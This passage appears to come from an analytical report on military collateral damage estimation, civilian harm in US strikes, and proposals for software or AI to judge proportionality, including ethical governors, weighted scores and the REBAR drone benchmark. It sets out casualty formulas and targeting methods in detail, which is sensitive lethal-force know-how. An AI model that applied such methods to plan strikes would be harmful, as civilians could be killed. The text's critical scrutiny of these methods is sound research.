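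For a moving target such as the convoy, analysts can draw the radius around the protected sites along its route instead. The estimate is low if they are reasonably confident the vehicles will be outside all these zones when the weapon explodes. To judge this, they must consider the convoy's speed, the weapon's flight time and any delay before launch.

### How analysts calculate expected casualties

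At level 5, analysts calculate the expected casualties for each affected building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Armed forces estimate the number of people from tables of typical occupancy for each kind of building in a region by day, at night and during special events. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

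Suppose an apartment building has four floors, each 100 feet by 50, for a total of 20,000 square feet. A quarter of it, or 5,000 square feet, lies inside the outer half of the radius. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day, the estimate is:

- At night: 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 5 casualties
- By day: 5 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, which analysts round up to 2

If forces may cause up to three expected casualties without higher approval, the analyst will mark the target "day attack only". But if a corner of the building reached a few metres into the inner half of the radius, the factor would be 1, and the estimates would quadruple to 20 and 5.

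The table describes where people are in normal life, and a battle may change that. If families from neighbouring streets had moved into the building for safety, the daytime estimate would still be 2 unless someone had noticed them. Analysts can replace the table with local observations when they have them. The Joint Chiefs say nobody should present the result as a precise "casualty count".

Analysts also count civilians inside a dual-use site as casualties, along with people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields. They don't count voluntary human shields, because the US military considers them participants in the fighting. If analysts don't know whether human shields are voluntary, they must count them.

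### Who sets the casualty cutoff value

The casualty cutoff value is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. The president or the secretary of defense sets it in the rules of engagement for an operation, and if they do not, the regional commander may. If the expected casualties exceed the cutoff at every time of day, the strike needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they have delegated that power.

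McNeal, citing public statements by US officials, writes that in Afghanistan the president or the secretary of defense had to approve any pre-planned strike by the NATO-led force that was expected to cause even one civilian casualty.

An estimate above the cutoff changes only who decides on the strike, not whether it is lawful. A strike above the cutoff may be lawful if the target is important enough, while a strike that would kill two civilians for almost no military gain may be disproportionate even if the cutoff is ten.

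The US military stopped using the cutoff in 2018, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), which cites the trade publication Defense Daily. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, and Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter who teaches at Columbia, write that the change loosened the requirement for higher review of strikes with high estimates. Commanders still have to comply with the proportionality rule, but there is no longer a standard number at which a more senior official must examine the case.

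### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimates "perishable", because people move and buildings change use. They also tell commanders not to treat the figures as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data".

The calculation leaves out several dangers. It assumes that every weapon and guidance system will work as designed. It excludes passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. It also excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off ammunition or fuel at the target. An estimate of zero therefore means that analysts expect no casualties among the people they know about, provided the weapon works properly and sets off nothing else.

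The tables are also based on rolling terrain and soft soil, and the radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. A commander who used the standard figures on a desert plain could underestimate the danger.

Attacks with tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns up to 105 millimetres do not need a formal estimate, because the danger from these weapons comes mainly from where the rounds land. Commanders must still apply the rules on distinction and proportionality.

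When a target may soon disappear, aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a quick "field" estimate, usually by radio. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. The convoy in Arkin's scene would be such a target.

### How often strikes that follow the process harm civilians

According to McNeal, less than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the process caused collateral damage. He attributes 70 percent of those cases to failure to identify the target and 22 percent to weapon malfunctions. In the remaining 8 percent, commanders had decided that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm.

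The Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. This would explain why careful estimates often fail to prevent them. If planners mistake a family home for an enemy headquarters, they will calculate the harm to the neighbours and treat the family as the target.

McNeal's figures date from 2011 and draw on public documents and field interviews. They depend on the military's own counts, so they leave out deaths the military never learned about. They also exclude operations that did not follow the process, and McNeal notes that following it is sometimes impossible in combat.

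His three causes (misidentification, malfunction and a deliberate decision to accept the deaths) add up to 100 percent, which leaves no category for civilians whom nobody noticed. If a bomb works properly and hits the right fighter but also kills a family that analysts did not know was in the basement, those deaths fit none of the three. Either such cases were very rare, or the people who did the counting classified them as something else or never heard of them.

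### Five kinds of error in Iraq and Syria

Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon. The assessments concern airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, during the campaign against Islamic State. Military reviewers judged just over 200 of the reports credible, meaning that civilian casualties were more likely than not, and rejected about 1,100.

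Hathaway and Khan identify five kinds of targeting error. Most of the figures below come from the New York Times, for which Khan also investigated strike sites in person.

| Error | Military's credible cases | Sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying the target | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents |
| Failing to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases and nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries |
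| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians entering the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases but 10% of casualties | No figure |
| Questionable judgments of proportionality | At least a quarter of casualties | No figure |

The shares overlap because a single strike can involve several errors. The last figure is Hathaway and Khan's own calculation. It covers cases that raise questions about the decision, which is a looser test than finding the strike unlawful.

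At the sites the Times visited, the number of civilian casualties was nearly double what the military had acknowledged. The two accounts differ partly because they use different evidence. Military reviewers relied almost entirely on video, which often lasted only seconds or minutes. Video can show a man walking into view just before a missile hits, but not a family under a roof. The records include only one case in which military officials visited a strike site to investigate.

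The site visits cover a few dozen strikes, and reporters could gather full evidence only where they could locate the impact and find witnesses, so the percentages may not apply to the whole campaign. Still, the finding that the military missed many casualties is a good reason to doubt McNeal's figure of less than 1 percent, even though his figure covers different operations.

### Civilians whom planners missed or discounted

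In March 2017, US forces attacked two supposed Islamic State headquarters in Tabqa, Syria. The intelligence for one came from a single report, nearly six months old, that a security chief often went there. Planners had taken the building off the no-strike list because they believed that only Islamic State used it. The military's later review found little to support that belief, and only a minute of video of the site from before and after the strike. According to the review, the attacks killed ten civilians.

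Planners also removed a hospital in Mosul from a list of restricted targets after concluding that civilians no longer used it. A week before the strike, they saw children at the site and judged that attacking at night would avoid harming them. The military later concluded that the strike had killed at least four civilians and injured six.

Sometimes planners saw civilians but left them out of the estimate. In March 2016, surveillance of a suspected chemical weapons facility in west Mosul showed ten children playing nearby. Planners decided that the children were only passing through and that a night attack would spare them. One person involved objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound, given local customs about where children play. The strike went ahead. The military accepted a report that the strike had killed ten children, while the Times found that it had killed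 21 members of a family.

In this case, the word "transient" implied that the children lived elsewhere and would be absent at night. If planners had treated them as residents, they would have judged night the most dangerous time to attack, since the whole family was likely to be at home.

A US strike in the al-Jadida district of Mosul in March 2017 involved two of the dangers that the method leaves out. US forces aimed at two snipers on a roof. The precision-guided weapon set off explosives inside the building, which collapsed and killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. Four more died in a neighbouring building. According to the military's investigation, the officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and could not have predicted their presence. Planners also did not know about the explosives.

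### Estimates adjusted to fit the limit

Analysts in the campaign against Islamic State were under pressure to produce low estimates. In June 2015, the Dutch air force bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in a strike that US forces had planned. Planners estimated that no civilians would die and thought the nearest civilian object was a shed. The explosion killed as many as 70 civilians and destroyed 111 buildings. The military did not know that many displaced families, unable to afford rent elsewhere, were living in the area.

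In the investigation records that Hathaway and Khan quote, the US Air Force's chief of targets said his staff had spent hours "working and reworking" the plan to make the estimate acceptable. Another specialist said that commanders commonly wanted both a building completely destroyed and a low estimate. The method leaves out secondary explosions, so choosing weapons with a smaller radius lowered the estimate without reducing the main danger, which was the explosives in the factory.

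Planners could also change the description of the target. In early 2017, they were about to strike a house where they believed Islamic State fighters slept. When they saw three children on the roof, they sent the plan back for review. By the next day, the casualty worksheet included the children, but planners had relabeled the house a weapons factory. A factory's higher value could justify the strike without review by a higher authority. The Times later found that the strike had killed twelve civilians, and it found no evidence of an Islamic State target at the site. Fighters did sleep in a house across the street, which the strike left undamaged.

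In another case, in Mosul in November 2016, forces used a larger weapon than they needed because they wanted to save the less destructive ones for later. The military's reviewer found no breach of law or policy but said that saving weapons should not have been the main consideration.

Hathaway and Khan point out that responsibility can disappear in such a process. The analyst may feel that the commander demanded a low estimate, while the commander relies on it in good faith. Both can then blame poor intelligence for the deaths.

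### Kunduz and Kabul

In October 2015, a US Air Force gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. General John Campbell told a Senate committee that the hospital was "mistakenly struck" and that US forces would never intentionally target a protected medical facility. The military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that they had not committed a war crime.

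Campbell's account implies that the people responsible for the attack did not recognise the building as a protected hospital. An estimate of harm to the surroundings could not have corrected that mistake. The rules may not even have required an estimate, since the instruction that the Joint Chiefs issued two months later exempts aircraft guns up to 105 millimetres, the kind that gunships carry.

In Kabul in August 2021, US forces also misidentified the target. During the withdrawal from Afghanistan, they were looking for a member of the local branch of Islamic State who they believed was driving a car with explosives. They instead followed an aid worker for an American charity. A drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children, as he pulled into his family home.

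US personnel made the mistake during surveillance, when they interpreted ordinary behaviour as part of a plot. According to Hathaway and Khan, the personnel saw signs of an attack when the driver carefully loaded a package, stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and had a gate opened and shut behind his car. None of these actions would have seemed unusual if they had not already believed he was a terrorist.

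Similar reasoning had led to a strike in Mosul six years earlier. Targeting staff saw men open and close a gate for arriving vehicles and took this as evidence of a guarded Islamic State facility. They saw no weapons, but reasoned that fighters often hid theirs. The strike hit two homes and killed four civilians. Since both the presence and the absence of weapons would have supported their theory, more video of the same kind might not have changed their minds. But the military's review suggested that longer surveillance might have shown women and domestic activity.

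### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base that US forces were attacking. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a US military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible for a strike on an Iranian girls' school. Officers at US Central Command had reportedly set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources also told Reuters that planners appeared to have used old intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using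 outdated targeting data*. The Pentagon said only that it was investigating.

The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a July 2026 CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this to save time and that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

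Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, citing the Washington Post, says an analyst reported the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the official targeting database. Pentagon investigators reportedly also found that Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting software, and expected it to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

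According to these accounts, the original error entered the database long before anyone planned the strike. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts should outline a school on a military base separately and presume that it is in civilian use, but this helps only if they know the building is a school. Recent images might have shown the fence and the separate entrance. People still had several chances to catch the error, including the 2019 report and the warnings CNN described.

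Human Rights Watch argues that the United States broke the laws of war by not taking all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the attack. Outlook India reports that Washington denies this. Details about the database and the software come from news reports on an investigation that was still open, so the final findings may differ.

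The Pentagon had meanwhile cut much of the staff who worked to prevent civilian harm. Its programme to improve planning before attacks and assess civilian harm afterwards had about 200 people at its height. Former staff told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90 percent of the programme, according to Straight Arrow News. Most commands had at most one adviser left. Central Command, which set the Minab coordinates, went from a team of ten to one person before officials restored a few posts.

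## Whether software can judge proportionality

A collateral damage estimate is a prediction, for example that a bomb will probably kill five residents. The proportionality rule also requires someone to judge whether five deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Armed forces already use software for the prediction, but lawyers and engineers dispute whether software could also make the judgment.

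### Predicting harm and judging excess

Investigators can check a prediction of harm against what happened. If a program predicts an average of five deaths per strike over 100 strikes and investigators find an average of nine, engineers know that it underestimates deaths by an average of four per strike. Nobody can do the same for a judgment about whether the harm is excessive. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) point out that no empirical test can establish whether a value judgment is true. Engineers could measure how often a program agrees with human experts, but the experts might be wrong too.

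Civilian harm and military advantage also have no common unit. Harm consists of deaths, injuries and damaged buildings, while advantage consists of things like ground gained or enemy operations disrupted. A program needs numbers for both, and the scale for advantage is arbitrary. If planners give a radar station 20 points out of 100 and allow one expected death for every 10 points, the rule permits two deaths. If they switch to a scale of 1,000, the same station gets 200 points, and the same rule permits 20 deaths. The limit therefore depends on the conversion rate, which the law does not supply. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan hoped that experts would help his team find this rate, but they could not.

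Any commander would prefer an attack that kills five civilians to one that kills ten for the same result. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) contrasts this easy comparison with harder ones, such as whether it is worse to destroy a museum with all its art or a hotel with civilians inside. If the enemy's high command were meeting in either building, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack. The legal test allows for this disagreement because it is based on what a reasonable attacker would have concluded in the same circumstances. Commanders must be able to say what advantage and what harm they expected, but they need not explain the exact weight they gave to each additional injured civilian.

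Military advantage also depends on the wider operation. Destroying a bridge might stop an offensive if an enemy brigade is due to cross it tomorrow, but achieve almost nothing if the brigade has already crossed elsewhere. The bridge and the houses beside it would look the same from the air in both cases. To score the target correctly, the software would need current information about both sides' plans, including some that commanders may not want to store on an aircraft the enemy could capture.

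Lawyers also disagree about which advantages count. An ICRC expert meeting on proportionality devoted one session to what makes an advantage "concrete, direct and military" and another to the relevance of protecting the attacker's own forces. A programmer would have to settle both questions before the software could score any target.

### A fixed table or a casualty cap

In Arkin's fixed table, a higher necessity score permits more harm. The table contains a judgment about how much harm is excessive, but whoever assigns the score has already made much of the decision.

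A simpler method is a casualty cap, where the governor blocks any attack that it expects to kill more than a set number of civilians. Exceeding the US casualty cutoff value only sent the decision to a higher authority, so it was not a cap in this sense. A cap ignores military advantage, so it cannot express the legal rule of proportionality. With a cap of five, a governor would permit an attack expected to kill four civilians to destroy one empty truck.

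### A weighted score

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a method for scoring options in simulations that test far more of them than a commander could review. The US Department of Defense partly funded the work. Each option gets a score for force protection, which stands in for military advantage, and a score for proportionality, which is higher when force is more acceptable. The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

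It derives the weights from the simulation data:

1. Run many simulated situations in each scenario and record both scores every time.
2. For each attribute, calculate the variance of its scores in each scenario. The variance measures how widely the scores spread.
3. Divide each variance by the attribute's total across the scenarios, which gives a share p.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, E = −Σ p ln p. With two scenarios, this is highest when both shares are one half.
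5. Divide each attribute's entropy by the sum of all the entropies. The result is its weight.

Akay and colleagues' example compares two scenarios in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon:

| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Average score in scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Variance in scenario 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance in scenario 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
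| Shares of variance | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Entropy | 0.576 | 0.500 |
| Weight | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Scenario 1 scores 9.94 (0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4) and scenario 2 scores 8.92, so the software ranks scenario 1 as the better place to use the weapon.

The formula contradicts the reasoning behind it. Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar for every option. But entropy is highest when the variances are equal, so the formula gives such an attribute more weight. If the variances for proportionality had both been 4.0, its weight would have risen from 0.46 to 0.55.

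They also argue that casualties should carry less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to separate the options. This makes sense for choosing between lawful options, but a weighted score always ranks one option first, even if every attack on the list would be a war crime. Adding the scores also lets force protection make up for poor proportionality, although a disproportionate attack is unlawful however well it protects the attacker's troops.

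In a second version, a human expert first predicts each scenario's share of the variance. In the example, the expert expected 0.7 and 0.3 for force protection and 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality. The software then weights each attribute by how far the simulated shares differ from the expected ones. The weights become 0.07 and 0.93, and the ranking reverses, with scores of 4.77 for scenario 1 and 9.86 for scenario 2.

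Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgment matters. However, the expert's figures forecast how the scores will vary, not how much civilians matter, and the attribute with the less accurate forecast gets more weight. If the expert had correctly forecast 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality, proportionality would have had zero weight. A third version compares the attributes' entropies with each other, but with only two attributes, its formula always gives them equal weights.

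The method assumes that a commander approves the scoring scales beforehand and chooses between the best options afterwards, which makes the flaws less dangerous in planning. But Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous weapon could derive the weights itself and use them to decide whether to fire, in which case no person would review the result.

### A model of values

Zurek and colleagues based their model on NATO's targeting procedure. The model scores each possible result of an attack by how well it satisfies two main values, military advantage and the wellbeing of civilians. For each value, the software multiplies each result's score by its probability and adds up the products. An attack with a 90 percent chance of an advantage of 50 and a 10 percent chance of none therefore has an expected advantage of 45.

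After removing attacks aimed at unlawful targets, the software applies five tests to the rest:

- No other target offers a comparable advantage with less harm to civilians.
- The harm is not excessive relative to the advantage, with a coefficient p marking the limit.
- No other available attack has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- The attack achieves the minimum goals that the commander set.
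- The weapon is lawful.

If several attacks pass all five tests, the software ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, it does not attack. Unlike Arkin's prototype, this design looks for a less harmful attack even when the harm is within the limit. It would choose the small bomb that kills nobody over the slightly more effective bomb that kills four.

The published formulas need correction before anyone could use them. The formula for the second test passes an attack if its advantage is no more than p times the civilian value. This would make a more important target harder to attack, the opposite of the rule that Zurek and colleagues describe in words. The third test, combined with the fourth, can also block every attack. A burst of gunfire that scratches a tank and endangers almost nobody may have the best ratio, but it would fail the fourth test because it achieves too little.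 A lawful missile strike would then fail the third test because its ratio is worse than the gunfire's.

Zurek and colleagues consider weighing advantage against harm fairly easy to program. They see assigning numbers to each as the main technical and moral difficulty. Experts could write formulas for this, or a machine-learning system could learn from examples that people have rated. Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests to remain explicit rules, so that investigators can see afterwards which test an attack passed and why.

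*Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* instead uses Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from linked factors. One of its models classifies an engagement as proportional or disproportional, and another assesses degrees of proportionality. These networks suit uncertain facts, such as how many people are in a building. But a result like "80 percent likely to be proportional" could mean that the number of deaths is uncertain, that experts disagree about how many deaths are too many, or both. A commander could reduce uncertainty about the facts by watching the building for longer, but this would not settle the disagreement.

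### How two methods can disagree

Suppose two versions of a governor assess the same two attacks, and planners have scored the military advantage of each attack out of 100. The first version caps expected deaths at five. The second uses the excess test from the model of values, which allows at most one expected death for every five points of advantage.

| Target | Advantage | Expected deaths | Cap of 5 | One death per 5 points |
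|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck | 10 | 3 | Permit | Block (limit is 2) |
| Command post | 80 | 12 | Block | Permit (limit is 16) |

The two versions give opposite results for each attack, and changing the cap would not make them match on both, because any cap high enough to permit the attack on the command post would also permit the one on the truck.

The ratio is closer to the law because it accounts for military advantage, but its result depends on numbers that people can reasonably dispute. With a limit of one death for every ten points, the governor would block both attacks. At the original rate, it would also block the attack on the command post if planners lowered the target's score from 80 to 55. The cap's practical strength is that planners cannot get around it by exaggerating a target's importance. Under a ratio, relabeling a house as a weapons factory, as planners did in the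 campaign against Islamic State, would raise the number of deaths allowed.

### How far experts disagree

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether people who know the proportionality rule apply it consistently. They surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

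Each participant read about attacks on an enemy army's headquarters and on a relatively small air base. In each case, there was no less deadly way to gain the same advantage, so that participants would consider only proportionality. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack must not endanger any civilians, that almost any number of civilian deaths was permissible, or that deaths were permissible up to a number they specified. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

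The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers. They also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies. Members of the public split fairly evenly between the three substantive answers, and their limits did not differ significantly between the targets. The table gives the limits set by those who named a number, with a range that covers the middle half of the answers.

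| Group | Headquarters, median | Headquarters, range | Air base, median | Air base, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

Even the middle half of the academics' limits for the headquarters varied by a factor of ten. The officers' median limit was 50 deaths, but their average was 11,448 because a few gave enormous numbers.

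Statman and colleagues looked for groups that agreed more closely. They found no substantial differences between academic disciplines, or between officers with and without combat experience. But Americans and non-Americans differed in how much they agreed among themselves, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

The survey probably overstates how much officers would disagree in a real headquarters, where they have more information, discuss the case and take legal advice. Naming the highest acceptable number of deaths is also harder than deciding on one planned strike. Two officers with limits of 50 and 200 would both approve an attack expected to kill 10 civilians. They would disagree only about attacks expected to kill between 50 and 200, where a commander most needs guidance.

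Irrelevant details can also affect experts. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), which summarises a series of experiments including this one, reports that ideology, the order in which experts saw cases, and numbers they had just read all influenced their judgments of proportionality. This matters for software that only advises a commander. According to *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, armed forces increasingly use AI to support targeting decisions, which raises concerns about human cognition and accountability. If a screen shows "acceptable casualties: 30", an officer who would otherwise have chosen 10 may choose a number closer to 30 and still regard the decision as independent.

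### The dispute over automated judgment

Human Rights Watch's influential 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued against automated judgment on the grounds that proportionality requires more than balancing quantities and that programmers cannot prepare a machine for the endless variety of situations it might meet. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* raises a similar problem from an engineering perspective. It describes proportionality as fundamentally difficult to assess, which makes it hard to turn into constraints a machine can check.

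According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock found that software advising commanders lacked the capacity for the contextual and qualitative judgments that proportionality requires. AI has since become much better at reasoning about context, so objections based on what machines can do are weaker than they were. But there is no agreed rate for converting between civilian deaths and military advantage, so even a much more capable system would have to adopt somebody's view of how many deaths destroying a headquarters would justify.

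*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested the targeting decisions of language models. A language model can weigh military advantage against civilian harm without an explicit formula, but the benchmark still needed thresholds for acceptable civilian harm, which it drew partly from military practice. Its scores therefore measure how closely a model's decisions fit those thresholds, and someone who rejected the thresholds would have no reason to accept the scores.

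*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that lawyers' reasoning about proportionality has come to resemble cost-benefit analysis, which makes AI appear to fit the law well. On this view, armed forces are in danger of accepting automated judgment too easily because the law already encourages them to think in quantities.

Supporters of automation have two main replies. One is that humans can make the judgment in advance for narrow conditions. Zurek and colleagues describe this as moving the human decision "forward", with the commander still responsible for the result. For example, a commander might decide that, in one valley and for the next six hours, destroying a missile launcher is worth up to two civilian deaths. The software would then only have to recognise the launcher and predict the deaths.

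This works as long as the commander's assumptions hold. If a ceasefire begins after three hours, or the launcher turns out to have no missiles, the advantage may disappear while the permission remains active. A short time limit reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

The other reply is to hold the machine to a stricter rule than the law. It might attack only if it predicts no harm to civilians or their property. It would then never have to judge whether expected harm was excessive, and the remaining danger would be a wrong prediction. But the governor would also block many lawful attacks, especially where civilians and military targets are close together.

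A low cap above zero does not have the same advantage. A limit of one death would permit killing one person to destroy a worthless target, which would be excessive. To keep every permitted attack within the law, planners would also have to list the targets that are always important enough to justify one death. An enemy who learned the limit could protect a target by keeping two civilians beside it.

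### Whether disagreement favours automation

If trained officers give answers that range from 30 to 200, the decision depends on who is on duty. A program would at least treat the same case the same way every time, and the order in which it received two cases need not affect its verdict. Another advantage is that outsiders could debate its coefficient before a war instead of reconstructing an officer's reasoning afterwards.

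But consistency makes a bad standard more harmful, because a coefficient that is too lenient affects every strike by every weapon that uses it, while an officer who is too lenient affects only their own strikes. The law also accepts a range of reasonable judgments about each case. A coefficient that gives reasonable answers for most targets could still give an unreasonable one for an unusual target, and the software would not detect the error.

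Training software on expert opinion would still require someone to choose a standard, by deciding whose opinions count and how to combine them. Those decisions would determine how many civilians the weapon may kill. If engineers trained a system on the officers' answers about the headquarters in the usual way, by minimising squared error, it would learn their average, 11,448 deaths, which is about 229 times their median. If the engineers used the median instead, the limit would be 50 deaths with the officers' answers and 125 with the academics'.

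The survey supports a cautious limit more than it supports any single correct one. For both targets, an enemy headquarters and an air base, about three quarters of those in each group who named a number would have accepted at least 10 civilian deaths. A governor with a limit of 10 for such targets would therefore stay within most participants' limits, though not those of people who thought no civilian deaths were acceptable. The figure applies only to these two targets, and planners would need new evidence for a bridge or a supply truck.

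Some of the researchers have since moved away from a numerical approach. *In Bello Proportionality* argues that the survey casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. Virtue ethics would be very hard to express as a rule for a governor.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards, because experts do not agree on a number. Software could help with both. It could block a strike from being sent for approval until someone had checked who was in the building and considered a smaller weapon, and it could store the predicted harm for investigators to compare with the result. A commander would still have to judge whether the remaining harm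 was excessive.

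## What simulated tests have measured

In 2009 Arkin and colleagues built a series of test scenarios in MissionLab and described two of them, the cemetery and the convoy. In both, the aircraft's control software always proposed an attack, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

The demonstration shows that the mechanism runs as designed. The rule check can stop a proposed attack, and the weapon search can change one. But Arkin and colleagues presented it as a test of feasibility and reported no error rate. To measure one, they would have needed many scenes with correct verdicts fixed in advance, so that they could count the unlawful attacks the governor permitted and the lawful attacks it blocked. A governor that was wrong half the time would still have a one in four chance of getting two scenes right. People could also dispute the right verdict at the cemetery, where the law might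 have allowed a careful attack.

### How REBAR scores a drone

Diller and colleagues published a much larger test in May 2026. Their system, REBAR (Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness), scores a machine against five principles that a Pentagon advisory board recommended for military AI in 2019: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

A simulator cannot measure words like these directly, so the researchers broke the five principles down into 43 key attributes, the attributes into 121 behaviours, and the behaviours into 135 observables. Observables are things a simulator can record, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. One observable can count towards several behaviours, and one attribute towards several principles.

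To create the scenes, a tester describes a mission in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into simulator settings. The tester can include ranges, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. Another program then varies the settings to produce up to tens of thousands of versions.

REBAR calculates the scores as follows:

1. Each observable gets a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, which depends on the conditions of the run and not on the drone.
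2. If the drone passes, its score is the difficulty plus a small adjustment, 4(x − τ), where x is its measured performance and τ is the pass mark. If it fails, it gets no score for that observable.
3. Each item higher up takes the lowest score among the parts below it that the drone passed.
4. Each item also gets a confidence value, which is the share of its parts that the drone passed.
5. REBAR averages the scores and the confidence values over all the runs.

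For example, if a drone must detect a vehicle in half of the camera frames and detects it in 80 percent of them at difficulty 20, it scores 20 + 4 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 21.2.

Diller and colleagues give a worked example with three observables and two runs. Observables 1 and 2 belong to one behaviour and observable 3 to another, and both behaviours belong to the same key attribute.

| | Difficulty | Run 1 | Run 2 |
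|---|---|---|---|
| Observable 1 | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Observable 2 | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Observable 3 | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Score for the attribute | | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence for the attribute | | 100% | 67% |

In the first run, the drone passes all three observables and scores 30, the lowest of their difficulties. In the second run, it fails the easiest observable, which drops out of the calculation, so it scores 50, the lowest remaining difficulty. The failure therefore raises the score but lowers the confidence from 100 to 67 percent. Over both runs, the attribute's average score is 40, with a confidence of 83 percent.

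The score measures how hard the conditions were when the drone succeeded, and the confidence measures how often it succeeded, so a buyer needs both. The scores alone would suggest that the drone did better in the second run, but if observable 1 were "do not mark a target beside a clearly visible child", the drone would have improved its score by marking the target. Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately at every level.

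The written formula for confidence does not match the example. The formula takes the parts directly below an item and divides the number that have a score by the total. In the second run, both behaviours have a score because the drone still passed observable 2, so the formula would give the attribute 100 percent confidence. The example instead counts the observables and gets two out of three. Under the formula as written, a failure could disappear from the results one level up.

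Counting observables has a different weakness, which is that each one carries the same weight. If a principle rested on 50 observables and the drone failed only one, by marking targets near bystanders in every run, the principle would still show 98 percent confidence. A tester would have to check the results for individual observables to find the problem. Users can also change the difficulty ratings to suit their missions, so scores from two tests are comparable only if both used the same ratings.

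### A drone that recognised bystanders but did not hold back

Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on their small search drone, which marks the military equipment it finds and has no governor. Before each run, the drone received the approximate location of the targets, their order of priority and the age of the intelligence. It then flew to the area, searched it in parallel strips and marked a target when it was sure enough of the identification. When the researchers changed only the order of priority, the drone took a different route, which shows that it was following its instructions.

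The 215 configurations of the scene had 12 levels of difficulty. The settings the researchers list combine in only 72 ways (4 directions × 2 levels of concealment × 3 civilian densities × 3 distances), so the configurations must also have differed in some other respect.

Diller and colleagues report results for five of the 43 key attributes, at eight of the 12 levels. The drone did well at four of them: classifying bystanders, classifying enemies, detecting objects in general and completing the mission. The fifth was withholding a target mark when bystanders were nearby, and its confidence there was low even in easy configurations. The researchers show this confidence on a chart but don't state the figure. They advise against using the drone in areas where civilian bystanders are likely.

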